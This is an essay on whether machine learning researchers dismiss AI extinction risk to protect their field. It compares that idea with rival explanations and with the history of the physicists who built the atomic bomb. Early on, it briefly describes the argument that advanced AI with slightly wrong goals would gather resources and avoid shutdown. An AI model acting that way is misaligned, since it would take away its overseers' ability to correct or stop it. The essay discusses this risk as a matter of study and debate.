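# Do machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk to protect their profession?

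## The claim, its rivals and what would tell them apart

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. It is used to build the chatbots, image generators and coding agents of the 2020s, and the people who work in it disagree sharply about how dangerous such systems could become. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and believes the chance is effectively zero. In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but many of their colleagues remained unpersuaded.

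The defensiveness hypothesis is the claim that machine learning researchers (people who publish or build in the field, at a university or a company) dismiss catastrophic AI risk partly because accepting it would threaten their field's reputation or funding, or their own self-image. Catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war, or worse. The extreme case, human extinction or permanent loss of control, is called existential risk.

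The sceptics reject the argument that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI. The argument is that developers may build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, but nobody yet knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its designers intend. A system with slightly wrong goals would usually pursue them better by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Nick Bostrom put forward the idea in a 2014 book, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, and it has circulated among researchers for years.

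The hypothesis concerns only the researchers who dismiss AI risk, not the whole field. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Karanam reports that only 3% of surveyed researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, but researchers who worry more about something else do not necessarily dismiss AI risk.

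### Three threats

The threat to reputation affects everyone in the field. If the argument is right, a field that sees itself as producing medical tools and better translation is also preparing a disaster, and its members share the blame. The threat to funding is narrower. Accepting the argument would strengthen the case for regulation or a halt, which would hurt people whose grants, salaries or shares depend on building more capable systems. The threat to self-image comes from a person's past work. Someone who has spent thirty years on neural networks, believing the work to be good, would have to reconsider those years. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has described being influenced in this way himself.

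These threats don't always affect the same people, which makes it easier to test them separately. Retirement removes most of a researcher's financial stake but not the stake in their self-image. A new employee with valuable shares and no publications has a large financial stake and little self-image at risk. The effect on funding could also go either way, because a warning that AI is powerful enough to end civilisation may attract investors as easily as it alarms regulators.

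### What psychologists have found in other groups

The hypothesis needs a mechanism by which such stakes could affect intelligent people's technical judgment without their lying. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning, in which a wish steers a person's reasoning towards a particular conclusion, usually without their awareness. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a certain conclusion still try to be rational. They search memory for beliefs and rules that support it and build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they would have used a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. If they cannot build a plausible justification, they give the conclusion up.

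In a 1987 study by Kunda, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference.

The study included men to answer an objection that had damaged this line of research in the 1970s. Critics had pointed out that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. A smoker who doubts a report on smoking may have thought smoking fairly safe before reading it, in which case the doubt is ordinary inference. Men who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably held the same beliefs about it as the women did, but had nothing to lose if the article was true. A comparable test of machine learning researchers would need people with the same technical beliefs and no stake in the field,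 and few such people exist.

Kunda also describes an experiment in which readers with a reason to disbelieve a medical study rated its methods as weaker than other readers did, but still recognised which parts were stronger. So a detailed and competent objection does not prove that motive played no part in it.

Claude Steele's work on self-affirmation offers a way to detect motive. In *The Psychology of Self-Affirmation* (1988), he proposed that people try to maintain a view of themselves as competent and good. When something threatens that view, they can accept the bad news, explain it away, or restore their sense of worth from an unrelated source, such as their friendships or religion. Sherman and Cohen explain in *The Psychology of Self-Defense* (2006) that if affirming a person in some unrelated way softens their resistance to a piece of information, the resistance was protecting their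 self-image. Writing an essay about friendship, for example, should not weaken an objection that rests purely on evidence.

The same logic extends to groups. Identity threat is information that implies something bad about a group or role a person values belonging to. Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015) studied it in people who play video games, in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*. In one experiment, 655 players, mostly students, read summaries of two studies, one finding that violent games cause aggression and one finding that they do not. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods between participants, so that neither method was always paired with the unwelcome result. The more strongly people identified as gamers, the more they criticised the methods of the unwelcome study. Identification made no significant difference to their criticism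 of the welcome one. The effect was small (a correlation of 0.16), but a defensive reaction should produce this one-sided pattern.

In a further experiment with 459 players, some participants learned that gamers as a group had done well on a word test. Among those who got no feedback, each extra point of identification with gamers on a six-point scale raised the odds of posting only criticism by about 70%. Among those who learned of the good result, the link disappeared. Nauroth and colleagues take this as evidence that the criticism served to repair the group's image. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because learning of the result did not change how participants rated the unwelcome study or what kinds of criticism they wrote. It seems only to have made them less inclined to criticise the study in public.

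Nauroth's group had earlier reported, in *Gamers against science* (2014), that the reaction depended on feeling stigmatised, and that strongly identified gamers extended their low opinion of a single study to the whole field of research. This resembles a machine learning researcher writing off AI safety as a discipline, but none of these psychologists studied machine learning researchers, and the two groups differ in at least one important way. Gamers have no special knowledge of aggression research, whereas machine learning researchers know a great deal about the technology in question. That knowledge gives them better grounds for objecting but also makes it easier for them to rationalise, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

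### Five rival explanations

David Krueger's *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023) gives an insider's account of the dismissal. Krueger once assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but after ten years in the field he came to think the main reasons were cultural and historical. The article contains three of the five rivals to the defensiveness hypothesis, and none of those three requires anyone to feel threatened.

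Krueger begins with the AI winters, periods such as the mid-1970s and late 1980s when AI's funding and standing collapsed after inflated promises. By 2012, he writes, after several rounds of hype, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. A researcher with that training hears "AI may destroy us" as one more grand forecast. This caution should apply equally to promises and to warnings. A researcher who dismisses both extinction and the idea that AI will cure all disease has probably learned from the winters, but the winters don't explain why someone would dismiss only extinction. Caution can also overlap with defensiveness, as when a researcher plays down the danger to protect the field's funding, fearing that alarm will bring on another winter.

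Krueger adds that when the concern returned, it came from outside the community, and researchers were too quick to treat the outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Similar distrust persists. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that when AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about AI's future, published results on extinction risk, some researchers suspected that its funding from backers of effective altruism had influenced the questions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and some of its funders have supported campaigns about existential risk. Asking who funded a claim is reasonable up to a point, but it means explaining the claim by the motives behind it, as the defensiveness hypothesis does with the sceptics' views.

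Krueger also says that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments. Field's survey of 111 AI experts is consistent with this, since 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would share subgoals such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance could cause dismissal, but it could also be a result or a form of it. People seldom read up on a subject they already find silly, and Sherman and Cohen count avoiding a threatening message among the defensive responses to it.

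Krueger gives little space to the most charitable rival explanation, that the sceptics know the argument and disagree with it for reasons. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some support for it. They used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and their premises, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. LeCun's case for optimism included the premises that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulative AI much as spam filters work, and that new techniques spread too quickly for any one party to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of a self-modifying system would require bug-free software for a century or more, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what present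 systems can do, but they differed over how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. Across the debate, Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

That is what honest disagreement would look like, but on Kunda's account motivated reasoning would look the same, since a person who wants a conclusion will find respectable premises for it. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the reasoning people expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led to those people's opinions, and they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

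*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position rigorously and that most of its arguments appear in popular media. This is awkward for the charitable reading, because it may mean that the sceptics have no rigorous case. But busy people rarely write journal articles against ideas they consider far-fetched, so the shortage of papers is poor evidence either way.

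The last rival explanation is a selection effect, in which people's existing views affect which field they enter. A student convinced that AI research leads to disaster is less likely to train for it, or will go into safety work instead. The people left building ordinary systems will then be more optimistic, which can look as if their jobs shaped their opinions. In Field's sample, safety researchers strongly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards it. This difference could have arisen whether the views or the jobs came first.

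Researchers may also be less confident that advanced AI will go well than these explanations assume. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the field's inaction less to such confidence than to differences of mindset.

### What each explanation predicts

More than one of the explanations can be true of the same person, but their predictions differ on the five points in the table. It is useful to divide the replies into substantive objections, which deny a stated premise or inference and give a reason that evidence could support or undermine, and defensive replies, which protect the speaker or the field without engaging the argument.

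| Explanation | Who is most dismissive | Effect of new information | Effect of new capabilities | When a person's job changes | What the replies look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensiveness | People with the most reputation, money or past work at stake | Little; people find fault with alarming evidence only | The conclusion stays and the reasons for it change | Views move towards the interests of the new job | Defensive: attacks on the source, changes of subject |
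| Reasoned disagreement | People with particular technical views, whatever their stake | Views move when it bears on a premise they stated | People who had doubted those capabilities move | No change | Substantive objections, stable over time |
| Unfamiliarity | People who have read least | A large shift on first meeting the arguments | Little, unless it leads people to read | Views move if the new job exposes them to the arguments | Answers to a crude version of the argument |
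| AI winters and hype | People who remember a winter and doubt all grand claims | Little from argument, more from a record of accurate forecasts | A large shift, as the old discount loses its basis | No change | References to past failed predictions, good and bad |
| Selection of optimists | People in ordinary AI development, from the day they joined | No special pattern | No special pattern | Views come first, and worried people leave | No special pattern |
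| Distrust of outsiders | People furthest from the groups that raised the alarm | Depends on who delivers it | Little, until trusted insiders draw the conclusion | Views move if the new colleagues are the people who warn | Questions about who is speaking and who pays |

Distrust and defensiveness both lead researchers to attack the source of a warning, but a warning from someone the field admires would help tell them apart. Researchers would probably give it a hearing if distrust was the obstacle, and find a new reason to discount it if defensiveness was. Separating selection from defensiveness requires knowing what researchers believed before taking the job and when that changed.

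Reasoned disagreement is the hardest rival explanation to tell from defensiveness, because motivated reasoners, as Kunda describes them, also produce plausible objections. New capabilities are the most helpful way to distinguish the two. Suppose a researcher dismisses the risk because they think machines cannot plan, and then machines plan. If the researcher changes their view of the risk, they were reasoning from that premise. If they still dismiss it for a new reason, they look more defensive, but only if they didn't already hold that reason. People often hold several objections and voice one, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence than what they recall afterwards.

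### Motive and truth

Even if the hypothesis passed all these tests, the danger from AI would be no larger or smaller. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy, and the video-game research illustrates this. Gamers attacked studies of violent games partly because the studies threatened them, but they may have been right to object. A later discussion of that literature by Sørensen, Elson and Rothmund (Rothmund had helped run the gamer experiments) included the point that newer work by Hilgard and colleagues gives reason for increasing scepticism about a 2010 meta-analysis central to the case against the games.

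A motive to dismiss AI risk does reduce how far a non-expert should rely on an expert's dismissal of it. Suppose, for illustration, that unbiased experts would dismiss the risk 80% of the time if it were small and 20% of the time if it were serious. A dismissal is then four times as likely if the risk is small, so a listener who started undecided should become 80% confident that it is small. Now suppose that half of all experts would dismiss the risk whatever the truth. Dismissals would occur 90% of the time if the risk were small and 60% if it were serious, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, and the same listener should be only 60% confident. The dismissal is now weaker evidence that the risk is small, but it is still not evidence that the risk is serious. A concession from this half-biased group is as informative as one from unbiased experts, because concessions would occur 40% of the time if the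 risk were serious and 10% if it were small, which is still 4 to 1. These calculations apply only when the listener is relying on an expert's word. If the expert gives an argument in public, others can check it, and the expert's motive has no bearing on whether it is sound.

The other objection to the hypothesis is that self-interest can explain worry about AI just as well as dismissal of it. Alexander lists several such explanations for why AI companies warn of catastrophe: they are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting the public from present harms, or seeking regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *red teaming existential risk from ai* suggests that a general foreboding about the future, coupled with motivated reasoning, may explain why distinguished experts are alarmed. Similar stories could be told about people who dismiss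 or fear nuclear power or climate change, so this kind of explanation fits every opinion about every danger and explains very little. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes a similar complaint about critics who answered warnings from company staff with "they're just trying to scare us". That answer may be true, but it conveniently fits what those critics already assumed.

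The remedy is to make the claim about motive specific enough to be proved wrong. Alexander does this for the corporate versions by checking dates. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, so his concern cannot have begun as a wish to sell Anthropic's products. Alexander goes further than his evidence when he calls all such stories clearly false, since an early and sincere belief can still become useful to a company later, and a founder can have motives besides money. But the method is sound, and it applies to both sides. A safety researcher who has built a career and a circle of friends around the danger also has an identity to protect, so the defensiveness row of the table applies in reverse. A defensive safety researcher would find fault only with reassuring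 evidence and would produce a new reason for alarm whenever an old one failed.

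## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1954

People who warn about AI often compare today's machine learning researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s and 1940s. The physicists left letters, a secret ballot and sworn testimony, so historians can compare what they thought at the time with what they remembered later. They responded to the danger in four ways. Some denied it because they thought nobody could release the atom's energy. Some accepted it but denied responsibility, arguing that other people would decide how to use the weapon. Some justified the work by arguing that an enemy might build the bomb first. Others tried to reform how governments would use and control it. Only denying the danger corresponds directly to dismissing AI risk, but a wish to protect oneself or one's field could also motivate people to deny responsibility or point to an enemy.

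### Moonshine

Physicists had known since about 1900 that atoms store enormous energy, and some scientists soon worried about it. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactivity, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, usually played down such ideas. He privately assured a friend that on so old a planet such an explosion would have happened long ago if it were feasible, and that he slept soundly (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

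His best-known dismissal came in September 1933, in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He declared that anyone who said physicists could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was talking moonshine. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors give a stronger version from a biography of Rutherford, in which he thought physicists "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. Newspaper readers also got the strong version. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand two days after the speech, reported that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

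Rutherford had a good argument for the cautious version. In 1932 two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters had to supply roughly six million times as much energy as they got back. A writer on the physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the method to making antimatter at a particle accelerator to burn as fuel.

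Rutherford was also responding more to hopes of cheap power than to fears of a bomb. He doubted both prospects for the same reason, as a researcher tired of hype would. He still left the question open, saying in a 1936 lecture that slow neutrons, which enter a nucleus easily because they carry no electric charge, opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them using little energy. But he did have a professional interest in the matter. Badash and colleagues report that he considered loose talk about the dangers of unrestricted science unhelpful to its progress, and that in about 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. A man protecting his field might combine public reassurance with private caution in this way, though Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether he meant the remark to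 the secretary seriously.

A clearer case of defensiveness is Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, half in jest, that physicists and chemists should stop work for ten years. Millikan attacked the "so-called humanists" who imagined a scientist blowing up the globe, and he blamed Soddy for raising the "hobgoblin". Badash and colleagues think he was worried about the public's opinion of science and its willingness to support it. He also argued from measurements of atomic masses, which showed that only the heaviest elements, less than one per cent of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. He overlooked the energy that light elements release when they fuse, and he failed to notice that one per cent of the earth's crust is a great deal of material. This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, since Millikan had a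 stake in the answer and stopped looking once he had found a respectable justification for it.

Distrust of outsiders also played a part. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, was in London when he read the report of Rutherford's speech. Soon afterwards it occurred to him that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics, and the first scheme he took to Rutherford used protons and could not have worked. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Patrick Blackett, another British physicist, told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Rutherford and Blackett had reason to reject his early schemes, but for several years hardly anyone helped him look for an element that would do what he described.

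### Fermi's ten per cent

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half its weight. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split in two, and Frisch called this fission. A chain reaction now depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Some would escape through the surface of the uranium, and impurities would absorb others. The reaction would sustain itself if at least one neutron from each fission split another nucleus, and it would grow if more than one did.

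Physicists who had doubted the possibility changed their minds quickly. Robert Oppenheimer, then at Berkeley, at first offered a proof that fission could not happen. His colleague Luis Alvarez remembered that within hours Oppenheimer saw the electrical pulses from splitting nuclei on a screen. Within minutes, Alvarez recalled, Oppenheimer suggested that neutrons should come out as well, and he was soon talking about bombs. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University had agreed with Rutherford when a reporter asked him in 1933, but by early 1939 he was arguing that the danger deserved attention.

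Rabi was then talking to Enrico Fermi, who had come to Columbia after leaving fascist Italy. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany would not learn of it, and he asked Rabi to put the idea to Fermi. The campaign soon failed. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him to explain, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it, and that he would be alarmed if a doctor treating him for pneumonia gave him that figure. Szilard recorded this account on tape about twenty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns against building superhuman AI, has since brought it to a new audience.

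Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down what nobody had shown, whereas Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions. Fermi was applying the ordinary standard for publishing a result, under which announcing something unproved is a mistake, while Szilard was applying the standard of a safety engineer. People can disagree in this way without hidden motives, even when they accept the same probability. Some of the disagreement over AI may have the same source, since many of the researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance in the survey Alexander cites presumably still disagree about what to do.

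Fermi's ten per cent estimate could be tested by experiment. Szilard and Walter Zinn borrowed equipment, rented a gram of radium and detected the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Szilard went home that night thinking that the world was "headed for grief", according to a government history published by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office. Fermi also found the neutrons in his own experiment, and he reconsidered his estimate.

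The remaining doubts concerned engineering. Niels Bohr found that the rare isotope uranium-235 did most of the splitting, and in April 1939 he argued that separating enough of it for a bomb would take a country's entire efforts. The United States later spent about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people on the project, so his estimate was sound, but he was wrong about what governments would do. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the isotope, rather than the tons others had assumed, and the British project revived.

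At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington in late April 1939, physicists debated in front of reporters whether a bomb could wreck a city. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone there raising a moral objection to making one. They think most physicists expected the next generation to build any such weapon, and note that many who worried feared Germany more than the bomb. C. P. Snow, the physicist and novelist who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, wrote on the eve of war that people could not be trusted with the bomb. But he saw "no ethical problem" in making it, because he thought every large laboratory would reach the same result and America had to get there before Germany.

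### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool in 1939, described how he overcame his horror and joined the work on the bomb. The Independent quotes him as saying that his "first reflex was to put the whole thing out of my mind", like a person ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease, but he still feared that somebody would build one. Miller (2005) quotes him on how he then "gradually" worked out a rationale and "convinced" himself that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Rotblat was describing his own motivated reasoning, which led him towards the work. His rationale was also reasonable given the evidence he had. By the summer of 1939 the German army had an office for nuclear research, and nobody outside Germany knew how little it would achieve.

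Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in New Mexico in 1944. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat (1985) explained himself forty years later in *Leaving the bomb project*, where he called the work a traumatic experience. In the part that the Nuclear Museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*, he asked why other physicists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too, and gave the reasons he had heard in conversations at the time and long afterwards. The most common was curiosity. These physicists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the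 bomb only after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that objecting would harm their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to leave the decision to others.

Nobody surveyed Los Alamos, so Rotblat's division of its scientists into a majority and a minority is one man's impression, and he was explaining the behaviour of people who had made the opposite choice from his own. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls his departure "far more complicated" than the moralistic account of 1985, though no less noble. James Chadwick, Rotblat's former professor in Liverpool, saw clear advantages for British physics in having him back. In a spoken account quoted in the profile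 *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat admitted that he had doubted almost from the start whether the Germans could succeed, and had carried on in case they found a shortcut.

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, did raise the question at Los Alamos. In the winter of 1944–45 (accounts differ on the date) he put up notices for a meeting on the bomb's impact on civilisation. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to talk him out of it but then came and spoke. He argued that the governments about to found the United Nations should do so knowing that such a weapon existed, which meant finishing it in time. Wilson and most of the audience accepted this and went back to work. Many years later Wilson said he wished he had stopped when Germany surrendered, and that he had known nobody who suggested it. Rotblat had left Wilson's group months before the surrender, but security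 officers had forbidden him to tell colleagues why.

The purpose of the work therefore changed from deterring Germany to defeating Japan and then to shocking the world into peace, while the work continued. Keeping a conclusion after losing the main reason for it is one sign of defensiveness, but it is weaker evidence here than it looks. The war with Japan was real, and many people probably had it in mind from the beginning. Curiosity also explains a good deal, and it is a reason to continue that has nothing to do with protecting one's reputation or conscience. The physicists who feared for their careers don't fit the hypothesis either, because by Rotblat's account their career concerns changed what they were willing to do but not what they believed.

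### The Chicago protest

The organised opposition came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists had designed the reactors that made plutonium. By 1945 the laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, then led a group of Chicago scientists in arguing against this.

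The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report, predicted that the bomb could not stay secret for more than a few years and that an arms race would follow unless nations agreed on effective international control. It also predicted, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that within ten years other countries might have bombs able to destroy more than ten square miles of a city. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. According to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, the committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the weapon over an uninhabited area in front of representatives of the future United Nations.

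Four senior physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, answered on the government's behalf in mid-June. According to the text reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". A few lines after giving this advice, they said that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

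In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Voters wrote the number of their chosen option on a slip and sealed it in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported votes from 150 people, about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost in American servicemen | 23 | 15% |
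| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

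Both sides could claim this result. Gizmodo quotes the reading that 87% favoured some kind of military use, which adds up the first three options, although only 15% wanted to use the bomb straight away. But 85% preferred something other than the most effective military use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was the vaguest, because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base. Still, the ballot shows that most of this group of weapons scientists, voting in secret, did not leave the matter to the generals.

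Meanwhile, Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition. In his first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It got 59 signatures at Chicago, and he rewrote it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked the president to use the bomb only if he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The 70 signers included Szilard, eminent physicists such as Eugene Wigner, research assistants, biologists and junior chemists. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard reminded colleagues that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis.

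Protesting could lead to retaliation. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser that day, looking for grounds to act against Szilard. Government files also contain two later lists that mark each signer of Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who edits the online copy of the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

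Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist at Los Alamos, refused to sign Szilard's petition. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, admitted that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". He had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me", and wrote that duty could have kept him out of such work but could not have drawn him into it. He thought no agreement could outlaw so decisive a weapon, and that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He argued that the accident of having invented the bomb gave scientists no right to a say in how it was used, and that their one duty was to get the secrecy lifted so that the public could decide.

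Teller's letter is hard to read as a simple defence of his self-image, since he began it by calling the work terrible and himself guilty. But his claim about responsibility let him do nothing, and he declared that scientists had no right to an opinion on combat use just after giving his own. His later accounts look more defensive. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *Martian perspectives* (2012) that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. In his memoirs, some five decades after the letter, Teller accepted that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility. He also withdrew the word "terrible" and wrote that building the bomb had been their job as scientists, which he said became clearer to him when he learned of Soviet progress. Soviet progress was a real reason, but he was using it to judge a decision he had made before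 he knew about it.

### Sin and sweetness

After Hiroshima, scientists' efforts at reform grew into a movement. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed the Federation of American Scientists, Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and many of them went to Washington to oppose a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. The reformers did not achieve their larger aim of international control. Oppenheimer helped write a plan for an international authority that would own the dangerous stages of nuclear production, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a version of it, and the arms race that the Franck Report had predicted began.

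In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947, Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin", and that they could not lose this knowledge. Several colleagues resented being included. Lawrence answered that physics had never caused him to know sin. The mathematician John von Neumann remarked that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin, a joke that attacks Oppenheimer's motive without answering his charge. Freeman Dyson, who came to know many of the Los Alamos physicists after the war, thought Oppenheimer meant only that they had enjoyed building the bomb. Richard Feynman, one of the youngest of them, recalled that von Neumann told him on a walk that he need not feel responsible for the world he lived in, and said the advice had made him happy ever since. Feynman's remark is the most direct evidence in this case that denying responsibility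 could protect a physicist's peace of mind.

Oppenheimer kept advising the government, and in October 1949, after the Soviet test, he chaired the committee that recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that Teller had championed. Its members gave both moral and technical reasons, and Fermi and Rabi wrote separately that such a weapon was an evil thing in any light. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and Fermi spent part of that summer at Los Alamos helping with the calculations.

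In April 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer explained how opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. He said the 1949 design had been a tortured thing, but the one Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 was so good technically that nobody could argue with it. When people see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb. Geoffrey Hinton later borrowed the phrase for his own work on neural networks. Taken literally, the testimony means that the committee's moral objection had depended on the design being poor. But Oppenheimer was defending himself against the accusation that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had good reason to make his objections sound technical and temporary. His claim about the atomic bomb is easier to believe, because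 Teller in 1945 and Rotblat in 1985, who otherwise agreed on little, also named curiosity as a main motive.

### How far the parallel holds

On their own, the physicists' denials of danger give little support to the hypothesis that AI researchers dismiss risk to protect their profession. Most of the denials came before 1939 and rested on stated premises, such as the inefficiency of proton beams. Rabi and Oppenheimer changed their minds when the discovery of fission removed those premises. Millikan comes closest to fitting the hypothesis, followed by Rutherford, who was irritated by talk of danger.

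Physicists also dismissed a second feared catastrophe, and they were right. In 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston considered whether a reaction might detonate all the water on earth, and judged the chance too remote to take seriously. In 1942 Teller raised a similar worry, that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it, and Teller helped write the later report that confirmed this. This case belongs alongside the moonshine story when that story is used to show that experts dismiss real dangers. The physicists could settle both questions by experiment or calculation, but nobody has found an experiment or calculation that would settle whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

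The later responses are better evidence of defensiveness, though about responsibility rather than danger. Nobody at Los Alamos could deny that the bomb was dangerous, because they had designed it to destroy cities and then watched it work. Kunda found that people give up a conclusion when they cannot build a plausible case for it, which may explain the form of the physicists' excuses. A physicist who wanted to feel innocent could no longer claim that the bomb was harmless, but could still claim that others had decided to use it. The AI case is different because developers do not intend a catastrophe, none has happened, and informed people dispute whether one will. A machine learning researcher can therefore still deny the danger, either to feel innocent or because they have weighed the argument and found it weak.

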